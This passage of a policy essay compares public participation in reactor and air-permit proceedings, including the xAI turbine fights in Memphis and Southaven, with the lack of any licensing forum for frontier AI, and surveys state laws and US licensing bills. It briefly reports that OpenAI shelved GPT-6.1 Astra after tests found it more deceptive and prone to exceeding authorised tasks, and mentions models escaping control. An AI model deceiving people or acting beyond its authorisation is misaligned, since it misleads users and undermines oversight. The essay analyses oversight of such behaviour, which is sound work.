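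A deadline suit works only if Congress gave the agency a duty to act, and the two sides may disagree about whether it did. Two environmental groups say the Clean Air Act requires standards for every type of incinerator and that the EPA has refused to write some of them for 25 years. The D.C. Circuit is considering their case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. To Decide If EPA Needs Stricter Incineration Rules*.

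### More enforcement, or only different enforcement?

Citizen suits against polluters were rare until the early 1980s. They increased sharply when the EPA cut back enforcement under President Reagan and national groups began working systematically through the discharge reports. This suggests that citizens were making up for missing government enforcement. But their suits could also reduce that enforcement further, if officials stop watching companies they expect someone else to sue.

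Christian Langpap and Jay Shimshack tested this in *Private Citizen Suits and Public Enforcement* (2010), using enforcement records under the Clean Water Act. They found that where citizens were more active, regulators monitored less but imposed more sanctions. Sanctions probably rose because a notice of violation embarrasses officials who have not acted and gives them 60 days to do so. The drop in monitoring is a drawback because an inspector can find a leaking tank that never appears in a company's reports. The study cannot completely rule out that a third factor, such as a state's politics, influenced both citizens and regulators.

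Citizen suits also do little for many of the places that need them. A right to sue is less useful where no group has the lawyers to use it. In *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top* (2021), David Adelman and Jori Reilly-Diakun found that the suits were concentrated in a few states, often ones that already took environmental protection seriously.

Critics have long objected that private enforcers choose easy targets. Michael Greve argued in *The Private Enforcement of Environmental Law* (1990) that environmental groups mostly sued industrial companies and neglected city sewage plants, which were often worse offenders. Justice Scalia, dissenting in *Laidlaw*, called such a plaintiff a "self-appointed mini-EPA" that picked its targets without public control. A government enforcer can weigh a small violation against a company's good record, or decide that a dirtier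 river needs attention first.

Lawyers who earn nothing if they lose do have an incentive to choose easy cases, where a company's own reports prove the violation. Pollution that nobody has to measure, such as most runoff from farms, rarely leads to a citizen suit. But an easy case can still be important, since 40 days of excess zinc do the same harm whether or not they are easy to prove.

Environment Texas and the Sierra Club sued ExxonMobil in 2010 over unauthorised emissions from its refinery and chemical complex in Baytown, near Houston. They eventually won a $14.25 million penalty, which a federal appeals court left in place in December 2024. Sewage systems now face suits too. In a Tennessee case, the Pacific Legal Foundation is arguing that outside groups should not be able to sue over water pollution at all, and observers expect it to take the argument to the Supreme Court, according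 to Willson's *Tennessee sewage case could reshape who polices polluters* (2026).

The objection about easy targets is partly right, because citizen suits enforce the rules that are easiest to check and regulators still have to look for violations of the others. Replacing public inspectors with private lawyers would be a mistake, but the evidence does not suggest that enforcement would improve without the lawyers.

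### A duty that Congress has already written

Both tools depend on what a statute already requires. The greenhouse gas petition succeeded because, under section 202, the EPA "shall" act once it finds a danger. The anglers can sue because a permit limits zinc to 1 milligram per litre. If the permit did not mention zinc, they would probably have no case, even if many fish had died.

A petition can ask for a new rule only from an agency with the power to write one, and a citizen suit cannot create a rule. People who object to a new technology therefore often have to look for an older law that covers some part of it, as opponents of xAI's data centres did when they sued over gas turbines.

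## What critics of frontier AI have without a licensing forum

Air pollution law covers the turbines at xAI's data centres because they burn gas, but no comparable law covers Grok, the AI model that the data centres train and run. As of December 2026, a company in the United States can train and release a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) without a decision from any government body, so critics have no application to read or proceeding to join.

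### Four sets of rules, none requiring approval

Critics have the fewest openings under federal law. A 2023 executive order required developers to report their largest training runs to the Commerce Department, but not to get approval for them, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A centre in the department tests some models before release, by agreement with their developers. Laws on consumer fraud, copyright and product liability apply to AI companies as to other companies, but they don't require a developer to get approval first. Anyone can petition a federal agency for a rule, but no agency has the power to license models.

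California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It places the most duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new model. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal risk assessments and report any "critical safety incidents". Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to publish the framework. But a company that follows its own framework and reports honestly can release any model the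 framework allows.

A member of the public can report a safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which does not have to hold a hearing or reply. The companies' incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from public records requests. Employees have stronger rights. If they suffer retaliation for raising safety concerns, they can sue and recover their legal fees. *SB 53* also overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so critics cannot get such rules from a city council.

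New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and imposes similar duties. Developers will have to publish a transparency report before they deploy a new frontier model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. A March 2026 amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Mondaq's *New York’s RAISE Act*, which predates that amendment, found no right for private persons to sue. The best opening for outsiders is probably a new state office's power to write rules, described in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), because New York agencies normally have to take public comments on a proposed rule.

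The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and order a model off the market, but it does not approve models in advance. Anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, but only the Commission supervises these models. Businesses that build products on a model can complain to the Commission directly, and a panel of independent scientists can send it warnings, but an ordinary critic has no equivalent of party status in a licensing hearing.

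### A reactor permit and a model release

Opponents of a nuclear reactor get all five levers from one government decision that the company has to wait for, while critics of a frontier AI model have to look for each lever separately.

| Lever | Reactor construction permit | Release of a frontier model in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Public notice of the application and of the chance to request a hearing | The developer chooses the date and whether to announce it ahead |
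| Documents | The application, the staff's reviews and disclosures to the parties | A published framework and model report, which the company can redact |
| Reasons | A written decision by the agency | The company's own account, with no duty to answer critics |
| Delay | The company cannot build the reactor until it has the permit | None, unless a judge intervenes under some other law |
| Court | A party can ask judges to cancel the permit | No permit for a judge to cancel |

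Court review is the hardest thing to replace, because the duty to give reasons is weaker without it. The Atomic Energy Commission changed its environmental rules in 1971 because a judge had checked its explanations against a statute. No statute sets a standard for judges to apply to a developer's published risk report or lets a critic test the report against the evidence, even if the report is longer and more candid than anything the Commission wrote.

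### A shelved model and a redacted review

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October as planned. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters also cites a report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

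Many critics would have wanted GPT-6.1 withdrawn, but OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided how much to reveal. In a licensing hearing, an intervenor could have asked for the test results and questioned the people who produced them. The hearing would probably have ended when OpenAI withdrew the model, much as Oyster Creek's owner made the first contention there moot by promising measurements. An intervenor would have mattered more for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. The intervenor could have asked whether it passed the tests GPT-6.1 had failed, and whether the tests or the pass mark had changed. Critics can still ask OpenAI these questions, but they have no way to make it answer.

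Anthropic let an outsider see much more, allowing METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, to review internal data. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

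That is a reasonable ground for keeping evidence from the public, but not from everyone. Reactor designs contain trade secrets too, and a licensing board can let an intervenor's lawyers and experts read them under a confidentiality order. In a licensing hearing, an intervenor could have asked for the same access to the evidence here.

METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This would make a good contention even under the strict 1989 test, because it disputes a specific statement in a company document and has expert support. If a board considered the point material, Anthropic would have to defend its report with evidence, and the board would rule. As things stand, readers have METR's judgement and Anthropic's, and the published review omits most of the best evidence. METR did see more than most reactor intervenors could have hoped to, because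 Anthropic wanted the review.

### Partial substitutes

Critics can still write to officials. In 2025 the White House asked for comments on what its AI Action Plan should contain and received more than 10,000. The plan was a statement of policy rather than a rule, so officials did not have to answer the comments, and commenters could not appeal if officials ignored their evidence.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gave outsiders a better chance. Independent experts wrote it over several drafts, with comments from about 1,000 participants, including companies and civil society groups. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that sign the safety chapter promise to send the Commission a safety report before releasing a new high-risk model. A good comment on a draft could therefore affect what regulators learn about many later models, just as a successful comment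 on a generic nuclear issue could affect many reactors. Critics still have no right to read the full reports.

State attorneys general had unusual power over OpenAI because it began as a charity. Groups of nonprofits and former employees urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block its plan to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with both offices. In October the attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring on conditions, including that OpenAI keep a safety committee that can halt the release of a model. This is probably the most substantial concession critics have helped win from a frontier developer, but they were not parties to the talks and cannot know how much their letters mattered. The method also depends on OpenAI's charitable origins, so it would not work against Google.

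The Federal Trade Commission can force a company to hand over documents. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly asked about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). A critic can send the agency a complaint but cannot read the documents the companies hand over, question their executives or appeal if the agency drops the matter. The agency is also looking for unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that has described a danger candidly is harder to accuse of deception, however serious the danger.

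Securities law has produced some candid disclosure. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose what would matter to investors, and can be liable for misleading them. In an amended filing on November 10, 2026, shortly before its shares began trading, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models. A reactor opponent might have spent months trying to get a similar admission. But the law protects investors, who can sue if a misleading statement costs them money, and does nothing for people who are worried about the progress itself.

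Private lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents and sometimes lead them to change a product. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company introduced parental controls the next month, and the timing suggests that the lawsuit and its publicity sped up their release. SB 53 may make some other suits easier. Lily Li, a lawyer quoted in IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, thinks consumers could use the disclosures the law requires as evidence of unfair or deceptive practices.

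### Fear of a disaster that has not happened

The Raines could sue because their son had died. Someone who fears that a future model will help terrorists make a biological weapon, or will escape its developers' control, has suffered no such injury. The danger is uncertain and not close in time, and it threatens everyone, so it is a poor match for the Supreme Court's requirement that a harm be imminent and personal.

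The other parts of the standing test are no easier to meet. The harm might depend on a stranger misusing the model, and in *Clapper* the Court was reluctant to rely on guesses about what independent people would do. An order against one company might also achieve little if its rivals were about to release similar models. Massachusetts overcame a version of that objection when it sued over greenhouse gases, but the state was already losing land to the sea and had a statute for the judges to enforce.

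Critics of AI also usually lack a statute to sue under. Even with standing, a plaintiff would have to name the law that a developer breaks by releasing a risky model after publishing the required reports. State courts are not bound by Article III, and California's sometimes hear public-interest cases from plaintiffs who have not been personally injured, but they too need a legal duty to enforce.

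Members of the civil rights organisation NAACP who live near xAI's turbines have a much simpler case. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) describes one of them, a nurse who rents a home less than a mile away, breathes the fumes while watering her plants and wears earplugs at night to shut out the noise.

### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

In June 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would build what it called the world's largest supercomputer in the city. Local officials had been negotiating privately for months. According to *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), whose lawyers represent the objectors, the company began installing gas turbines soon afterwards. Residents noticed the turbines, and when SELC asked the county health department for the permits in August, the department found none.

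The company applied in January 2025 for a permit to run 15 turbines. In April SELC hired a plane and photographed 35. The mayor claimed that only 15 were running, so SELC sent up a thermal camera, which showed more than 30 operating. The objectors had to use aerial images to get information that would normally have been in a permit application.

Hundreds of people attended a county meeting on the permit that month, and everyone who commented opposed it. The county granted the permit on July 2. The Greater Memphis Chamber praised the decision as evidence-based and described the turbines as backup power. xAI told WREG, a local television station, that the permitted turbines would make the site the lowest-emitting facility of its type in the country.

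A threat to sue had more effect. On June 17, 2025, SELC notified the company on behalf of the NAACP that it would sue under the Clean Air Act in 60 days. The company then removed all the unpermitted turbines. It may have planned to do so anyway once it had its permit, but by then it had run them for about a year. The objectors also appealed against the permit. In December the county's air pollution board heard seven hours of arguments, and several members expressed serious concerns, but the board dismissed the appeal as moot.

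The publicity did lead the city council, in August 2025, to set aside a quarter of the tax revenue from xAI for the communities closest to the company's sites.

### Across the state line in Southaven

On the day SELC appealed in Memphis, an xAI subsidiary bought a former power plant across the border in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply a second data centre called Colossus 2. Between August and December 2025 it installed 27 turbines there without permits. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mississippi's environmental regulator had told the company it needed no permits because each turbine sat on a trailer and would stay less than 12 months. SELC says the first public sign of the turbines came in November, when neighbours complained about the noise.

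The Clean Air Act requires a permit for a new plant of this kind that could emit 250 tons or more a year of a regulated pollutant. The NAACP calculated that the 27 turbines could emit over 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. A permit would have required the best available pollution controls. Mississippi would also have had to make information about the application public and take comments, so the exemption deprived the neighbours of notice and documents.

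The company applied in January 2026 for a permit for 41 permanent turbines. Hundreds of people came to a hearing in February, and nobody spoke in favour. Three weeks later the state's permit board unanimously approved the application. Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI’s Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines* reports that the permit requires pollution controls and emissions modelling, and that a company representative told the board it "goes above and beyond what is required by law".

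There is some evidence that permit controls can reduce pollution even when objectors lose. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* cites xAI's own figures, which show that the 41 permitted turbines could emit over 1,300 tons of harmful pollutants a year. The NAACP's estimate for 27 unpermitted turbines is higher, even though it counts only nitrogen oxides. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from opposing sides and measure different things.

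The objectors appealed, arguing that the permit relied on faulty data. In November 2026 the board heard two days of evidence and upheld its own decision, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (2026). (SpaceX had bought xAI early in the year.)

The NAACP gave notice in February 2026 of a citizen suit over the temporary turbines and sued in April. The company kept adding turbines and had 57 by mid-May, according to Gizmodo's *Under Trump, DOJ Moves to Intervene in NAACP Lawsuit*. By October the case concerned 69. The NAACP asked the court to order them shut down while the case continued.

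In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and dismiss it. It could not rely on the bar for diligent prosecution, because the government was not prosecuting xAI. *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem* (Coleman, 2026) explains that the department argued it could end the suit because enforcement was the government's responsibility and the military relied on Grok. The department compared the case to fraud suits that private persons bring in the government's name, which the Supreme Court has let the government dismiss. Coleman, a law professor, doubted the comparison, since the fraud statute expressly allows dismissal and its plaintiffs need not have been injured themselves.

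Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case on October 19 but refused to let it dismiss the suit. She wrote that Congress meant individuals to be able to sue when governments decline to enforce the Act (Lin, 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*). The government then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it could end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

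On October 30 Brown rejected the company's request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" and that the state's contrary opinion did not bind her. She has not yet decided on penalties or whether to order the turbines shut off. Meanwhile, the state has let the company run some of them for five months beyond the original limit because the permanent turbines were late.

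Even if the plaintiffs won completely, the company might pay little in fines. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, so one violation lasting a year could cost about $45 million. *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* (Daly and Condon, 2026) puts the price of the data centre at $20 billion. A judge could find many violations, which would raise the total, but an order to stop the turbines would be a much greater threat to the company than a fine.

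### What an air permit covers

None of these proceedings could consider whether Grok was safe. The permit board had to ask what the turbines would emit, whether the air would still meet federal standards and which controls the company should install. Even if a resident had proved at the February hearing that Grok would give anyone instructions for making nerve gas, the emissions model would not have changed, and the board would have had no legal reason to refuse the permit.

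The remedies have the same limit. If Brown shuts down the turbines, xAI can buy power from the grid or train the same model somewhere else. A data centre running entirely on solar power could train a far more dangerous model without needing an air permit for its electricity. A federal environmental review would probably not fill the gap, because *Seven County* lets agencies leave out the effects of separate activities they do not regulate.

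In the Southaven case, arguments about what the model does helped only the company's side. The government argued that Grok was too valuable to the military for a court to cut off its electricity, and Utility Dive reports that a Defense Department official testified in support. The NAACP had no legal basis for arguing that a model that helps choose military targets deserves closer scrutiny, because the Clean Air Act contains no test of whether an AI model is safe.

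Some opponents of AI in general may still support a fight over turbines or water because it slows a company down. That is a legitimate use of the law if the pollution complaint is sound, as it appears to be in Southaven. But these fights put pressure on companies based on where they build and how they get their power, which has little to do with how carefully they test their models.

### Would hearings be too slow?

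Someone who believes in publicity and staff pressure could reply that critics of AI are better off without a forum. Vox reported in May 2024 that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI abandoned the practice within about a week, sooner than any agency could have held a hearing.

Models also change much faster than reactors. If a hearing on GPT-6.1 Astra had begun at the end of September 2026 and taken the 262 days that the NRC now aims for in its standard cases, it would have ended in mid-June 2027. OpenAI released a successor in November 2026. Hearings on every model could therefore deal mostly with systems that nobody planned to use any more, or stop a company from selling anything current. Coleman's complaint that building an energy project requires everyone to agree, while any one court or official can stop it,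 would also apply to AI.

But quick pressure does not always favour caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The staff had helped to defeat the board that had formal power to oversee the company. Publicity also depends on someone finding out first, which took a plane in Memphis and could take a leak at an AI company.

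Legal action has only sometimes been followed by quick change. In Memphis, the unpermitted turbines were removed within weeks of the threat of a lawsuit. In Southaven, the number of turbines rose from 27 in February, when the NAACP gave notice of its lawsuit, to 69 in October, despite national publicity and hearings at which no resident supported the company.

Delay is a strong reason not to hold a nuclear-style hearing for each new model, but a much weaker reason to deny critics a right to see evidence or get a written answer, which need not take long. METR's evidence already existed when Anthropic redacted it, and a critic's expert could have read it under a confidentiality order without delaying a release.

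## Proposals to license frontier AI, and the public's place in them

A licensing law would give critics of frontier AI an opening, because companies would have to wait for a government decision, but it would not automatically give critics a part in that decision. Nuclear opponents can intervene because section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act entitles anyone whose interest may be affected to a hearing. Drafters of AI bills have paid much less attention to outsiders.

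Many of these bills are not licensing bills at all. They create one or more of four duties or powers:

- Under a licence, a company may not train or release a model until an agency approves it.
- Under a testing duty, it must submit the model for evaluation but may release it whatever the result.
- Under a reporting duty, it must publish information or send it to officials.
- Under a blocking power, it may release the model unless an official orders it to stop.

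A licence is the most useful of these to critics because the agency has to decide whether to grant it, and a court may be able to review that decision. If officials can block a model but don't have to, *Heckler* makes a choice not to block it very hard to challenge.

### Early proposals for a licence

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. That July, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked for AI companies, called for safety standards, enforcement, and registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were building. They discussed licensing as one possible form of enforcement, and warned that it could slow innovation and that industry might capture the regulator.

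Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework that September. Under it, an independent body would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, on condition that they tested models before release and reported incidents. The framework also proposed a public database of AI systems and a right for people to sue over harm. It did not explain how the body would decide on licences or who could object.

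The Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group, made a much more detailed proposal in its *Model Legislation* (2024), a complete bill for Congress to borrow from. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through it section by section in *RTFB*, but skipped most of its rulemaking procedures. Under the bill, a company with a "high-concern" system would need separate permits for the hardware, for training, for deployment and for possessing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Three judges, chosen at random from an agency panel, would review each application with help from outside technical evaluators, normally within 60 days. A company that lost could appeal to a board and then to the courts.

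### Testing, auditing and a ban

Blumenthal and Hawley's next proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would require anyone developing a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or weights on request. A company that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day and could not release the model. But the bill set no pass mark, so a company that cooperated could release a model that did badly. The department would also have about a year to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended "licensing requirements".

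Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license auditors rather than AI developers. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. The auditor would report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. A bad report would not stop a release. The company would have 14 days to tell the auditor how it planned to respond, and the auditor would then have a week to judge whether that was enough. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

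The bill also forbids large developers from operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the bill gives the department no power to reject a company because its model is dangerous.

Other proposals from 2026 also stop short of a licence. In July, Representative Ted Lieu proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, 2026, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*). Senate negotiators considered requiring AI firms to design safe products, with a role for federal courts (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate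 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Another Senate bill would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

The 2026 bill closest to nuclear licensing came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and a pause on other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before release, and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. A board of experts would advise the agency, but the summary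 describes no role for anyone else.

The bill gained attention after Democrats won the November elections. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes it as effectively a permit system for work on advanced AI, in which the head of the new department would define "advanced". Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027, and President Trump could veto what the next Congress passes. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the threat of a veto as a reason for Congress to settle on light rules.

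Testing and reporting have better prospects than licensing, at least for now. Senator Maria Cantwell's October principles called for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). A governance expert quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) saw bipartisan support for safety requirements, possibly including independent tests and reports on companies' safety frameworks.

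### What outsiders could do under each proposal

The table compares the proposals on six points. "No provision" means the text does not address the point. For the 2024 and superintelligence bills, "none mentioned" means Mowshowitz's review and the sponsors' summary mention no such provision.

| | 2023 Senate framework | 2024 model bill, per Mowshowitz | 2025 Risk Evaluation Act | 2026 FRONTIER Act | 2026 superintelligence bill, per Sanders and Casar |
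|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Licence | Four permits | Testing duty | Reporting, licensed auditors, blocking power | Ban, pause, then model review |
| Public notice | Database of AI systems, but no notice of applications | None mentioned | No provision | A report on each new model, by its release | None mentioned |
| Access to the application | No provision | None mentioned | No provision; testing is classified | No application; redacted audit reports | None mentioned |
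| Who may become a party | No provision | The applicant; an agency official may also contest decisions | No provision | Only the developer, in a hearing on an emergency order | None mentioned |
| Funding for participants | No provision | None mentioned | No provision | No provision | None mentioned |
| Petitions or private suits | Private suits over harm | Private suits over harm | No provision | Petitions for rules; state attorneys general can sue developers | None mentioned |
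| Court review | No provision | The applicant can appeal | No provision | Review of emergency orders | None mentioned |

General law would fill some of these gaps. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency writing licensing rules would normally have to take comments and accept petitions to change them, and a person with standing could challenge a final licence in court. But the Act does not entitle outsiders to a hearing on someone else's application, so Congress would have to add that right, as it did for reactors. A federal licence might also require an environmental impact statement, though that would be much better suited to assessing a data centre's water use than whether a model deceives its users.

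The FRONTIER Act offers outsiders the most openings, even though it does not license models. The Commerce Department would have to take comments on the minimum requirements it sets for every large developer's safety framework. The public could also report safety incidents in confidence, but the department only "may" review those reports, while it "shall" review reports from developers.

The bill gives hearing rights only to the developer. A developer whose model the Secretary provisionally suspends can get a hearing and a decision within 30 days of applying. It can see all the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary has to show that the evidence supports the order. A critic who thinks the Secretary should have suspended a model has none of these rights. Only federal officials and state attorneys general can request review of excessive redactions, and the audit reports held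 by the department are exempt from public records requests. The bill would also probably displace much of California's and New York's laws on frontier AI.

### Who would benefit from a licence

Supporters of licensing think some harms would be too large or too hard to reverse for lawsuits and fines to deal with afterwards, and they doubt that companies will restrain themselves. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to stop or pause if their safeguards couldn't keep up with a model, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. That goes a little too far, since OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, though only by its own standards.

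Neel Guha and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubt that a licence would work as its supporters expect. Officials would have to judge models even though experts have not agreed on how to measure whether a model is safe or trustworthy, and they would have to choose between conflicting aims such as openness and security. A vague standard would favour a company with many lawyers and a good relationship with the agency over a university or a start-up. The largest companies can also most easily afford to comply with federal rules, though OpenAI's call for such rules in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* does not prove that it wants protection from competitors.

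The 2024 model bill's criteria for a permit included the applicant's resources and reputation. Mowshowitz, who supported many of the bill's aims, worried that officials could use these criteria to refuse Elon Musk a permit or keep out newcomers. He also thought the bill's other criteria would effectively rule out publishing the weights of a high-concern model, because nobody can monitor or shut down copies that other people hold.

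Congress can protect small developers through exemptions, such as the FRONTIER Act's exemption from its licensed audits. An earlier bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, declared that new requirements should not "bar new entrants". Public hearings might help too, because a start-up could object to a standard that only its largest rivals could meet. But a large company could use the same hearing to delay a competitor, much as brand-name drug makers have used citizen petitions against generics.

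Some people want strict approval without public hearings. Mowshowitz objected that the 2024 bill gave companies several chances to overturn a refusal, even though the worst mistake would be to approve a dangerous model. If only the applicant can appeal, courts will correct decisions that are too strict but never review those that are too lenient. The bill partly addressed this by letting a second official contest decisions in which the agency's head had not been cautious enough, and Jules Robins, a reader of the bill whom Mowshowitz quotes, liked that provision.

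This official would resemble a state consumer counsel, but with access to secrets and the ability to act quickly. A counsel inside the licensing agency is less independent than most state advocates, however, and Robins worried that confidentiality rules would hinder the bill's Deputy Administrator for Public Interest.

The United States may already have a form of approval without a public procedure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". No statute requires companies to get this approval. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, the administration also reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier developers in August 2026 but did not publish it. Security may justify keeping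 some of it secret, since the process began after warnings about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. But without published criteria or reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are stopping the most dangerous models or models from companies they dislike.

### Fitting a hearing into five months

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. The NRC's March 2026 proposal was meant to finish most contested reactor hearings in 8 to 14 months. At that speed, a hearing that began when Fable 5 came out would have ended between February and August 2027, at least three months after Fable 5.2 came out. A company that released a model every five months would have two or three 14-month hearings open at once.

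If companies had to wait for a licence, they would probably release fewer models with larger changes between them. That would reduce the number of hearings, but it would also keep useful improvements from customers, including fixes that made a model safer. An agency could shorten the wait in several ways, each with a cost for critics:

- **Start during training.** Critics could dispute the planned tests and pass marks while the company was still training the model, leaving only the results for the end. The 2024 bill's separate training and deployment permits would suit this. However, some dangerous abilities might appear only in the finished model.
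- **Settle common questions by rule.** The agency could choose the tests and pass marks for all models, and a hearing would cover only whether one model met them. Critics could not argue in that hearing that a pass mark was too low, just as reactor opponents cannot challenge a radiation limit.
- **Exempt small changes.** The 2024 bill offered a form of less than two pages for specialised systems such as weather forecasting. Companies would have good reason to describe a large change as a small one.
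- **License the developer for a fixed period.** Fable 5.2 could then have come out under the same licence as Fable 5, with a hearing when the licence came up for renewal. Critics would lose the power to delay a particular release, and a later hearing could not recall weights that a company had already published.

To finish a hearing within the 2024 bill's 60 days, an agency might publish the application and a redacted test report on the first day, take contentions until day 15 and rule on them by day 20. The parties would then have 25 days to exchange written evidence, and the panel would have 15 days to write its decision. Sixty days is about 40 percent of the time between the two Claude models, but the added delay could be much shorter if the hearing overlapped with the company's final tests.

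The main problem is the 15-day limit for filing contentions, half the time the NRC now allows in its simplest cases. A group with a paid expert might meet it, but a volunteer who had just heard of the model probably could not. A fast hearing would therefore need earlier notice, and perhaps grants paid before the case begins.

### Weights, test results and dangerous details

Nuclear cases also involve secrets. The NRC can let an intervenor's lawyer or expert see security information, such as how guards would respond to an attack, if that person passes a background check, needs the information for the case and agrees not to disclose it. In the mid-2000s, the physicist Edwin Lyman saw such information for a group opposing the use of plutonium fuel at Duke's Catawba plant, and the licensing board heard the security dispute in private.

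Outside critics are not guaranteed a hearing. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a closed hearing on the risk of a terrorist attack on spent fuel at Diablo Canyon. The commission refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2011.

An AI licensing board could use similar arrangements, with different rules for different secrets. Critics would rarely need a copy of the weights, and giving them one would be reckless because anyone who stole it would have the model. Their expert could test the model on a secure computer at the company or a government laboratory. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company can make auditors who check whether it follows its own safety framework work on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. The Act's licensed auditors must describe any important limits on their access, and a licensing board would need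 the same information from a critic's expert.

Test results are easier to share. Many contain trade secrets but nothing that would help a terrorist, so an ordinary confidentiality order would be enough. The public could usually see the pass mark, the number of trials and the overall score.

The hardest material to handle is a model's answers about weapons. Suppose a company reports, based on 100 test questions, that its model gives no serious help with making nerve gas. A chemist with clearance reads the answers for an intervenor and concludes that 12 of them would help an attacker. The panel could hear the chemist in a closed session, then publish a decision stating that the company had misjudged 12 answers, without revealing how to make the gas.

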